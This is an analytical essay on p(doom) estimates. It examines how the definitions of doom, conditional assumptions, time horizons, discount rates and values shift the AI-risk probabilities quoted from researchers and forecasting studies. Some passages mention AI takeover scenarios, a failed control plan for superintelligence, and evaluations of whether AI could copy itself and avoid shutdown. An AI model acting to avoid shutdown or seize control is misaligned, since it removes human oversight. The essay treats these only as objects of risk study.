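Harms objected more fundamentally that humanity controls its fate, so it makes little sense to put a probability on something we have the power to decide. When Shapira pressed him, he gave a figure between 80% and 95%, but only for the case where developers keep pushing ahead. Shapira replied that his own 50% already averaged over the chances of pausing and not pausing, and Harms told him not to average the two cases.

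A single p(doom) averages over different scenarios, so it can hide a lot of agreement. Three people might all put the risk at 90% if companies race ahead and at 10% if governments stop them. The first is certain that the race will continue, so her p(doom) is 90%. The second thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, which gives 50%. The third is 90% sure that governments will act, so his is 18%. They agree about how dangerous AI is in each scenario and disagree only about whether governments will act. The third may be campaigning for a ban, and his number may be low because he expects to win.

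Tegmark assumed no regulation when he gave his figure of over 90%, but he doesn't expect that to happen. This may help explain why Doom or Bloom lists him closer to bloom than Hinton and Bengio. Ball's low number, by contrast, seemed to depend on people being careful. He suspected that OpenAI, Google and the other developers would not release a model that looked able to overthrow the government. So part of the gap between the two men's numbers came from how much human caution each had assumed.

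It can still be reasonable to put a probability on something people can influence. A surgeon can put an operation's chance of success at 70% and still do everything possible to make it work. Most people also have so little effect on the outcome that devoting their lives to the problem would barely change their forecasts. The objection to such forecasts is stronger for people who run companies or countries. If the head of an AI company says that rivals will almost certainly race ahead, the rivals may conclude that this company will race too and speed up in response, which helps make the forecast true. In such cases it is more useful to estimate the probability of the outcome under each course of action.

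### False authority

In 1662 John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before they turned six. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with p(doom), because anyone with the same records could check Graunt's calculation.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She writes that rain forecasters have physics and centuries of records, while nobody has data on extinctions caused by AI. She thinks averaging experts' estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, worries that when someone who leads alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, most people without a technical background will assume it is an expert estimate. That is plausible, though neither Shendruk nor Gold tested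 it.

They are mostly right about where the numbers come from. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Tegmark is a partial exception. He and three students calculated how often one popular plan for controlling superintelligence would fail, and got 92% in their most optimistic scenario. But that is the failure rate of one plan in a model, and turning it into a forecast for the world takes judgement.

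A lack of data doesn't show that the risk is small, since it is no more evidence for 0.01% than for 50%. It also doesn't mean that people should leave the numbers out. Gold accepts that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but wants employees of AI companies to warn the public in words. Yet if Hubinger had written only that AI might well kill everyone, he would have had the same evidence, and readers would have had less idea how strong his claim was. Yann LeCun made a definite claim without a percentage. According to Scribner, he said that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is a comparison others can dispute.

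People can also easily lose a number's conditions when they repeat it. Hubinger said "within the next decade". In an article about taking such figures too seriously, Shendruk changed this to "by 2030".

Someone who gives a carefully worded number may still not be trying to predict anything. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the other reasons people make forecasts. He retells a story about Louis XI of France, who had decided to execute his astrologer and mockingly asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him. Shendruk suspects that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do. To judge what a stated p(doom) reveals about someone's beliefs, a listener therefore has to consider what the speaker hoped to achieve by saying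 it.

The usual way to hold forecasters accountable is to define an event exactly, set a deadline and wait, but if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to check. Harford describes a partial solution, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades studying forecasters. The project has AI systems forecast smaller disasters as well, starting with a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People will be around to score those forecasts, and the results may help us judge how far to trust the forecasts of larger disasters. The systems currently forecast a chance of under 0.5% that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030, and under 5% by 2050.

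Even an accurate forecast might leave out what people need to know. Harford recalls a big maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast how much computing power the world would need. The forecast may have been accurate, but the planners hadn't thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know. A government that somehow learned the true p(doom) would have a similar problem, because it still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered plague or for machines that slowly take over the economy.

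## What does each person mean by doom?

"Doom" can refer to several events, and the same person can give each of them a different probability. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Most of the confusion involves four events:

- Extinction means that no humans are left.
- AI takeover means that AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. Humans may survive it.
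- Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. A takeover could cause this, but people could also hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back.
- Loss of most of humanity's potential means that the future is permanently and drastically worse than it could have been. Extinction counts, and so might a pleasant life in which humans never again decide anything important.

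This list leaves out some disasters that many people would call doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, uses "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population but allow civilisation to recover. A war that killed a billion people would be catastrophic in this sense, but existential only if humanity never recovered.

### Paul Christiano's estimates

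Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, published separate estimates for several of these events in April 2023. People kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and he thought the question had many versions with different answers. His figures may not match his current views, but few people have divided their reasoning about doom into so many parts. By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete.

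| Event | Christiano's estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die in that period because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Of the 46%, 22 percentage points come from takeover and 9 from mass death without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war. The remaining 15 come from other ways of ruining the future during a period of very fast change, such as creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

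Christiano's p(doom) depends on which of these numbers is used. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, more than twice Bengio's 20%. His figure for takeover would have put him almost level with Bengio, and his 11% would have put him next to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whom they list at 10%. The list is meant to show the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but more than half of Christiano's 46% involves no takeover. He said that if AI merely sped up the world and something else then killed everyone, he wouldn't call that dying "from AI".

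None of the four figures is for extinction, since by "most humans" Christiano meant more than half. His probability of extinction within the ten years can't have been above 20%, and was probably lower. Buterin said on Shapira's podcast in 2025 that his p(doom) was 12% and that he gave extinction by 2050 at least 9%. The two men's p(doom) figures differ by 34 percentage points, but their probabilities of extinction may be close, because extinction makes up at least three-quarters of Buterin's figure and less than half of Christiano's.

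Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, and told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. So the difference between his 20% and his 22% means very little. The difference between his 11% and his 46% is too large to dismiss, and it comes entirely from which event he is estimating.

### Does disempowerment count?

In a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, 21 people picked from eleven scenarios the mildest one they would still call doom. The scenarios ranged from a future full of suffering to one in which everyone gets much richer but inequality grows. About 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

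Most of the 21 volunteers left out something that the usual definition of existential catastrophe includes, even though they discuss the subject often. A sample this small, from one forum, can't show how most people use the word "doom". One respondent put 60% on disempowerment without mass death, so that person's p(doom) changes by 60 percentage points depending on whether this outcome counts as doom.

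Someone on LessWrong suggested that optimists who give doom 10–20% might implicitly give existential catastrophe 90–98%. The argument relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Suppose a woman gives extinction a probability of 15%. She gives 80% to a future in which AI systems take the rest of the universe and leave humans to live well in the solar system, and 5% to futures in which humans keep their full potential. If doom means extinction, her p(doom) is 15%, but her probability of existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition is 95%, because the solar system is a tiny share of what humanity might have had.

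Another forum member replied that getting the solar system sounded like a good outcome. That judgment depends on a person's values, but the arithmetic is correct regardless. The argument shows that someone could hold both numbers without contradiction, but it gives no evidence that any particular optimist does.

The definition matters much less to people who think outcomes between extinction and paradise are unlikely. One critic of the forum poll thought its middle scenarios were unstable, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way of those in power "just end up dead". Anyone who believes this will give takeover and extinction nearly the same probability. Changing the definition would therefore barely move that critic on a doom-versus-bloom scale, but it would move Christiano a long way and could change whose positions are closest to his.

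Surveys of AI researchers might suggest that wording makes little difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked about extinction in three ways, with one question about future AI advances in general, one about human inability to control advanced AI, and one about the next 100 years. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the version. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, also covers a fourth question, about "extremely bad" outcomes. It reports a median of 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other.

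But all three versions of the extinction question covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They differed in cause and deadline, and none separated the two outcomes, so the similar answers don't show that researchers would consider the two about equally likely. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the field of existential risk also combined them. The median estimate was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, which doesn't show how many respondents expected survivors.

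### Conditions

Two people who mean the same event by "doom" can still make different assumptions about what will happen before it. Lea is certain that someone will build AGI and thinks it would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Omar doubts that anyone will build it but thinks the chance of catastrophe would be much higher if someone did. If AI can cause a catastrophe only after someone builds AGI, then p(doom) is the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given AGI.

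| | Chance that someone builds AGI | Chance of catastrophe if they do | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lea | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Omar | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Lea and Omar both put doom at 10%, but if a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, Lea would stay at 10% and Omar would jump to 50%. They would also see a proposal to stop AGI differently, because Lea thinks AGI is 90% likely to avoid catastrophe and Omar thinks it is 50% likely to.

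The 50% in Omar's row is a conditional probability, and lists of p(doom)s often mix conditional and unconditional figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, conditional on someone creating superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 about a scenario in which developers build transformative AI very soon. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of a takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. Grey and Segerie list him at 50%, the middle of that range, without a condition, though the figure may come from another statement.

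*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends that people give at least two numbers: the chance of doom if developers build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the chance of doom with everything taken into account. The difference between the two reflects how well a person expects humanity to handle the problem, rather than how hard the problem is. A reader objected that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could greatly overstate the risk, and people would inevitably quote it as a forecast. That is a good reason to keep the condition attached to the number. Conditional estimates are still useful, because people deciding whether to use present techniques need to know whether those techniques are good enough.

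The condition "if nobody acts" is hard to define. Christiano put the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 15%. He said it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, and might be 80–90% if nobody made an effort for the indefinite future. He also doubted that the condition was fully coherent. A company that makes its AI follow instructions because customers won't buy it otherwise is arguably making an effort, and it is hard to imagine a world in which companies don't do that.

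The person Christiano was answering had given a figure of over 95%, but on a different condition, that whatever measures people try are not enough. Catastrophe is close to certain by definition on that condition, so we can learn little from the figure about how dangerous AI is. Christiano still thought they really disagreed, because he had seen no convincing argument that takeover happens by default.

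A survey at Harvard shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a condition by comparing different groups. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used a question from the survey of AI researchers and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023.

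Kestin and Soares say that the added condition may have raised the answers. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. To isolate the condition's effect, someone would have to give it to a random half of the same audience. Christiano's 15% and 50% are better evidence that a condition can matter a lot, at least for him, because he gave both numbers.

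### Yudkowsky's case against p(doom)

The first of Yudkowsky's five objections to p(doom) also concerns conditions. He thinks people should want "action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe if someone takes a particular action. He adds that people with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how the world works, as Lea and Omar do. Someone who gives several conditional probabilities largely answers both complaints.

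Yudkowsky's other objections would apply even to a well-defined number. He thinks that forcing intuitions about the future into probabilities can damage them, and he avoids doing it himself. Most people have also never trained in calibration, which means learning to say 70% about things that happen 70% of the time. He also thinks p(doom) has become "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder for people to think about the underlying questions without social pressure. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an interviewer his number for a similar reason. He wasn't confident in it, and he thought that routinely asking for quick guesses makes them seem more important than they are.

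One reader told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable result of his own writing, because he had published an essay discussing humanity's survival in log-odds. He replied that the essay was about changing the odds and never gave an absolute number.

Other readers defended the numbers. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover and never give a bottom-line estimate of it, though he put more value on probabilities that depend on particular facts and plans. Another pointed out that people can check several numbers against each other, which they can't easily do with intuitions. For example, because Christiano published the parts of his estimate as well as the total, one reader could diagram how the parts overlapped, and another could notice that the 11% left out deaths more than ten years after powerful AI.

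Yudkowsky proposed asking instead for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, but readers objected to that question too. They asked whose policy he meant, and whether a policy had to lower the risk to 10%, 1% or zero to count as "preventing" extinction. One reader compared the question to asking in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. A defender answered that when someone says a door needs a new hinge, nobody complains that the hinge only has some probability of working. Someone replied that fixing a door is much easier than predicting the future.

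The policy question shares one of the faults that Yudkowsky finds in p(doom). Someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who thinks it will be naturally kind have very different ideas of how the world works, but they could both answer that no policy is necessary. The question is more useful than p(doom) for learning what a person wants governments to do, but it can't replace a question about what the person expects to happen.

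### Can people just define it?

Speakers can reduce the ambiguity by saying which event they mean. "I think there's a 22% chance of AI takeover" takes no longer to say than "my p(doom) is 22%", and a listener can ask about anything still unclear. When a reader asked Christiano whether "dying" meant literally everyone, he clarified in two sentences.

This works well in a conversation if everyone pays attention, though Shapira missed that Ball and Tegmark were talking about different events. Definitions are even easier to lose when someone copies the numbers into a list. Globaia's *How It Could Go* keeps them in a chart by giving each person's estimate a marker whose shape shows which question they answered. But the estimates share one axis, so readers have to remember to compare only markers of the same shape.

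The question can also be unclear because the person asking hasn't chosen a specific event. When Shapira, in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, asked the political streamer Destiny for his p(doom) in February 2026, Destiny asked what it meant. Shapira called doom "a variable definition", roughly the permanent end of humanity's future, and let him include causes other than AI. Destiny gave less than 1% for extinction from any cause in the next hundred years, and less than 5% for an event that left under a tenth of humanity alive. An hour later Shapira asked about "AI doom in the next twenty years", and Destiny said he would "up it to five percent". His estimate had risen at least fivefold if he meant extinction, but it might hardly have changed if he meant mass death.

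Even when people say what they mean by doom, their probabilities aren't comparable if each means a different event. Placing people on one scale requires asking them all about the same event under the same conditions.

People will still disagree when they share a definition, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did when their answers to the same question about human extinction differed enormously. Better definitions would remove the apparent agreements and disagreements that arise because people mean different things by doom, but they would also require a separate line for each event. The woman who expects humans to live well in a solar system surrounded by AI would be at 15% on the line for extinction and 95% on the line for existential catastrophe, and whoever draws the chart would have to decide which one to call doom.

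## How much does the time horizon change a person's place?

A probability of catastrophe also needs a deadline. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is much more alarming than a 10% chance by 2100, but both fall at the same point on a p(doom) scale.

### Turning a deadline into a yearly risk

A simple way to compare figures with different deadlines is to find the constant yearly risk that would produce each one. If the risk in any year is *h*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in those years is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

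A risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. The century figure is below 100% because each year's risk applies only if nothing has gone wrong before then.

If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of doom within ten years, that implies a risk of about 1.05% a year. If another gives 10% by 2100, which is 74 years away, that implies only 0.14% a year. So the first forecaster thinks each year is about seven times as dangerous as the second does. If both kept their yearly risks constant, the first would have to give 54% by 2100, and the second would give 1.4% for the next ten years.

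Small changes in the wording of a time horizon can greatly change the yearly risk that an estimate implies. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as once calling a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity "in the next 20 years" a reasonable number. That is about 0.5% a year, half the yearly risk of a 10% chance over a decade. When Shendruk changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", she raised the yearly risk implied by his number from about 1% to about 2.4%.

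### When the danger comes all at once

A constant yearly risk is a reasonable model of dangers such as accidental nuclear war, which could happen in any year that countries keep missiles ready to launch, but it may be a bad model of AI. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up over time. With surgery, most of the danger comes during one operation, and a patient who survives it can expect many more years. Researchers call the first kind of danger state risk and the second transition risk.

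Suppose Rosa thinks AI will always carry a 1.05% risk of catastrophe each year. Theo thinks the only dangerous moment will be when developers first build superintelligence, and that this moment has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. He puts the chance that it comes within ten years at 50%, by 2100 at 90%, and within a thousand years at 100%.

| Deadline | Rosa's p(doom) | Theo's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
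| Ten years | 10% | 10% |
| 2100 | 54% | 18% |
| A thousand years | over 99.9% | 20% |

Rosa and Theo are at the same point on a ten-year scale. On a thousand-year scale, Rosa is at the doom end and Theo is much closer to the bloom end. Nobody could predict this difference from their ten-year figures without knowing how each thinks the danger arises.

Many people who worry about AI think more like Theo, and some of them expect the dangerous period very soon. In their November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks arrival in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. For people with such views, the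 next few years could contain much of the risk, so it would make no sense to multiply that risk over a century.

The transition may still take a while, in which case the deadline depends on which part people are timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer matter, from a visible takeover and from the moment when everyone is dead. Someone who expects years to pass between the first and the last could give a 10% chance of reaching the point of no return by 2030 and almost no chance of everyone being dead by then.

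### Dated forecasts from 2026

Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Two months later, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave about 20% for a single year. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, compares the two statements and complains that neither man sounds like someone who expects an apocalypse.

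But Shlegeris was describing a broader set of harms, in which AI systems with the wrong goals would stop people from living normally by killing or enslaving them, or through collateral damage such as a major war. His estimate of the chance of extinction within the year could be anywhere from zero to 20%, so we can't tell from these statements which man thinks extinction is more likely.

Some forecasts conflict in ways that their different events and deadlines can't explain. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of various sizes, puts the chance that AI kills a tenth of the world's population by 2050 at under 5%. Hubinger must put that chance above 10%, because an AI that kills everyone by 2036 has also killed a tenth of them by 2050. According to Harford, the Outlook's chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, including nuclear war and pandemics,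 is 8.5%, which is still lower than Hubinger's figure for extinction by AI alone.

In September 2026, the month he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance that humans would catastrophically lose control of AI within a year and a 15% chance that they would within three years, as Dellinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*. A constant 4% a year would come to only 11.5% over three years, so he seems to have expected the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first, averaging nearly 6% each.

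By November he thought the chance of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. In 2023 he had put the chance of a takeover at 22%, with no deadline. Listing 22% for 2023 and 10% for 2026 would make him look less worried, although the 10% covers only twelve months.

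The table shows what these forecasts would imply if the risk were the same every year.

| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | 10 years | over 10% | over 1% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of human control | 3 years | 15% | 5.3% |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | 1 year | about 10% | about 10% |
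| Shlegeris, November | AI ends normal life | 1 year | about 20% | about 20% |
| AI Risks Outlook, reported in October | AI kills a tenth of humanity | to 2050 | under 5% | under 0.2% |

The last column is useful for comparing the forecasts, but extending them to longer periods would be a mistake. At 20% a year, normal life would have an 89% chance of ending within a decade, which Shlegeris didn't claim. He might think the danger will be much lower if the world gets through the next year or two.

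Some forecasts can't go in the table. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, writes that there is about a 50% chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. That sentence gives no date, so a yearly risk can't be calculated from it.

### Two groups, a century and a millennium

The most detailed evidence on time horizons comes from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over eight weeks in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

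The study had 22 participants. Eleven were "skeptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and two were subject experts. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers, many of whom worked on AI safety. The organisers found them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searching more widely.

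The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The skeptics and the concerned group hardly changed each other's estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not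 because of the skeptics' arguments.

The next few years would not settle much of the disagreement either. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

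One participant suggested asking about longer periods and a wider range of outcomes. The new survey covered AI causing extinction, halving the population, or pushing average well-being below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median probability that one of these happens in each period, and the yearly risk that the medians would imply if they all belonged to one person.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned, per year | Skeptics, per year |
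|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% | | |

Over the whole thousand years, the chance of a bad outcome is 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, going by the last row. (Medians don't have to add up. The skeptics' three periods sum to almost 40%, which would leave no gap at all.)

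It would be easy to conclude that the long horizon made the disagreement disappear, but the survey had also changed the event. The two changes can be separated, because the survey asked about the broader outcomes before 2100 as well:

| | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | about 170 to 1 |
| Broader bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | about 5 to 1 |
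| Broader bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 4 to 3 |

The broader event widened the gap in percentage points, and the longer horizon closed most of it. If the gap is measured as a ratio, however, the broader event closed most of it. How much of the agreement we attribute to the horizon therefore depends on how the scale spaces probabilities.

The horizon can also reverse the groups' order. On a scale that covered only the 22nd century, the skeptics would be four times as far toward doom as the concerned group. If the world reached 2100 without any of these outcomes, the medians imply that the concerned group would see only about a 6% chance of one in the following nine centuries, and the skeptics about 35%. Like Theo, the concerned participants mostly expect one great danger this century, while the skeptics expect a slower, lasting one.

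The two groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in nearly all economically relevant fields. The skeptics thought robotics, adoption and a long tail of difficult tasks would hold AI back after that. One skeptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

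The organisers picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general. The survey is also better evidence of how people imagine the future than of how dangerous it will be, because thousand-year forecasts are close to untestable. Most evidence that forecasters can be accurate comes from questions that resolve within two years, and many participants stressed how little they trusted their own long-run numbers.

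### Later work from the same institute

The institute has since looked for more questions that people could settle sooner. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions whose answers would be informative about the risks from AI. If people with different long-run forecasts can agree on what to watch for, they can learn something from each other before 2100.

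The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

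| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 raises the forecast tenfold, while switching from slow to rapid progress raises the 2100 forecast only fivefold. The implied yearly risk under rapid progress is about 0.2% until 2050 and about half that afterwards, so these experts seem to expect the danger to be somewhat concentrated in the earlier decades, but far less so than the concerned group did.

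A constant yearly risk fits the forecasts for smaller disasters better. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by that date. A constant risk of 3.9% a year would produce almost exactly the same two numbers. One might expect this pattern for accidents and cyberattacks, which don't depend on a single turning point.

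### Bad decades and good centuries

A time horizon can also reflect what someone values. Some skeptics in the 2023 study took seriously a future in which AI leads to a collapse of civilisation through war or economic disaster, and humanity then recovers and either controls AI or does without it. Whether that counts as doom or bloom depends on how much weight someone gives the later centuries compared with the terrible years before them.

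Suppose Uma is certain that AI will bring thirty dreadful years and then 970 wonderful ones. Viktor is certain that it will bring thirty wonderful years and then 970 dreadful ones. If a dreadful year scores −100 and a wonderful year +100, Uma's thousand years average +94 and Viktor's −94.

Most people give a year in the distant future less weight than next year. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in *T* years is worth 1/1.03ᵀ of the same benefit today, so a good year a century from now counts for about 5% of a good year now. At that rate, the first thirty years of a thousand-year horizon get 59% of the total weight.

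| | Average without discounting | Average at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Uma: bad decades, then good centuries | +94 | −18 |
| Viktor: good decades, then bad centuries | −94 | +18 |

Uma and Viktor change places once the rate rises above about 2.3%. Nothing in either forecast has changed.

People discount the future for different reasons, and some of them, such as the risk of dying, belong in the forecast. For example, a man may prefer a holiday this year because he might be dead by next year. Bostrom counts the risk of death separately and uses the discount rate only for what economists call pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it happens later.

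Pure time preference is hard to defend over very long periods. At 3% a year, one death today would count as much as about seven trillion deaths a thousand years from now. But many people would also reject some consequences of a zero rate. Uma's thirty dreadful years could include the whole adult life of everyone she knows, yet without discounting they make up only 3% of the total.

p(doom) has a choice of horizon built into it as well. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, so Uma's p(doom) is zero however bad the thirty years are, because humanity recovers. If Viktor's dreadful centuries mean that humanity has lost its potential for good, his p(doom) is 100%, even though he expects everyone alive today to do very well. Pew's question about excitement and concern would probably put them the other way round.

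### People alive now and people not yet born

Two people who reject discounting can still disagree about whose future counts. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, an approach philosophers call person-affecting. He assumes they have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well and medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years.

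In his simplest model, the choice is between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is greater than 40 years, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% could therefore expect AI to give people alive today another 140 years on average, more than three times the 40 they would have without it. That person would be near doom on a scale of p(doom) but near bloom on a scale of expected years of life.

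The result depends heavily on how much life AI would add. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall from 97% to 33%.

Developers could also wait, since they may learn to make AI safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Discounting the future tends to lengthen the best delay, because it reduces the value of living extra centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon. It can instead shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner.

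Average lifespan leaves out a lot of what people care about. By the same arithmetic, a plan certain to kill 97% of humanity would be acceptable if the survivors lived 1,400 years each, since the average would be 42 years. Most people would find that monstrous. They want their children to outlive them and the world to carry on, and a calculation of their own remaining years includes neither.

Counting everyone who might ever live changes the answer much more. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Delaying superintelligence by a century would take up at most a ten-millionth of that time, so on this view the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by even a thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best for this reason. He left a fuller analysis of this view out of the 2026 paper.

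Perhaps few people hold either view in its pure form. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia, and care relatively little about people alive now in other countries.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares, the first two names on Doom or Bloom, may belong elsewhere on the scale if the time horizon is long enough. They want a ban on superintelligence with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. They could be close to certain of doom if anyone builds it this century and still hope that it will go well if it is built a few centuries later.

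## Do people agree on which futures would be good?

People can agree about what AI will do and when, but still disagree about whether the result is good. Dee gave catastrophe a 30% chance, flourishing 70% and little change 0%, which averaged +40. Suppose her 70% combines a 30% chance of abundance in a world that humans run with a 40% chance that AI successors replace humanity and build a splendid civilisation of their own.

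Dee would be proud of such successors, so she scores both futures +100. Wes gives the same probabilities, but he thinks replacement would be as bad as any other way for humanity to end, so he scores it −100.

| Future | Probability | Dee's score | Wes's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30% | −100 | −100 |
| Abundance run by humans | 30% | +100 | +100 |
| Replacement by AI successors | 40% | +100 | −100 |
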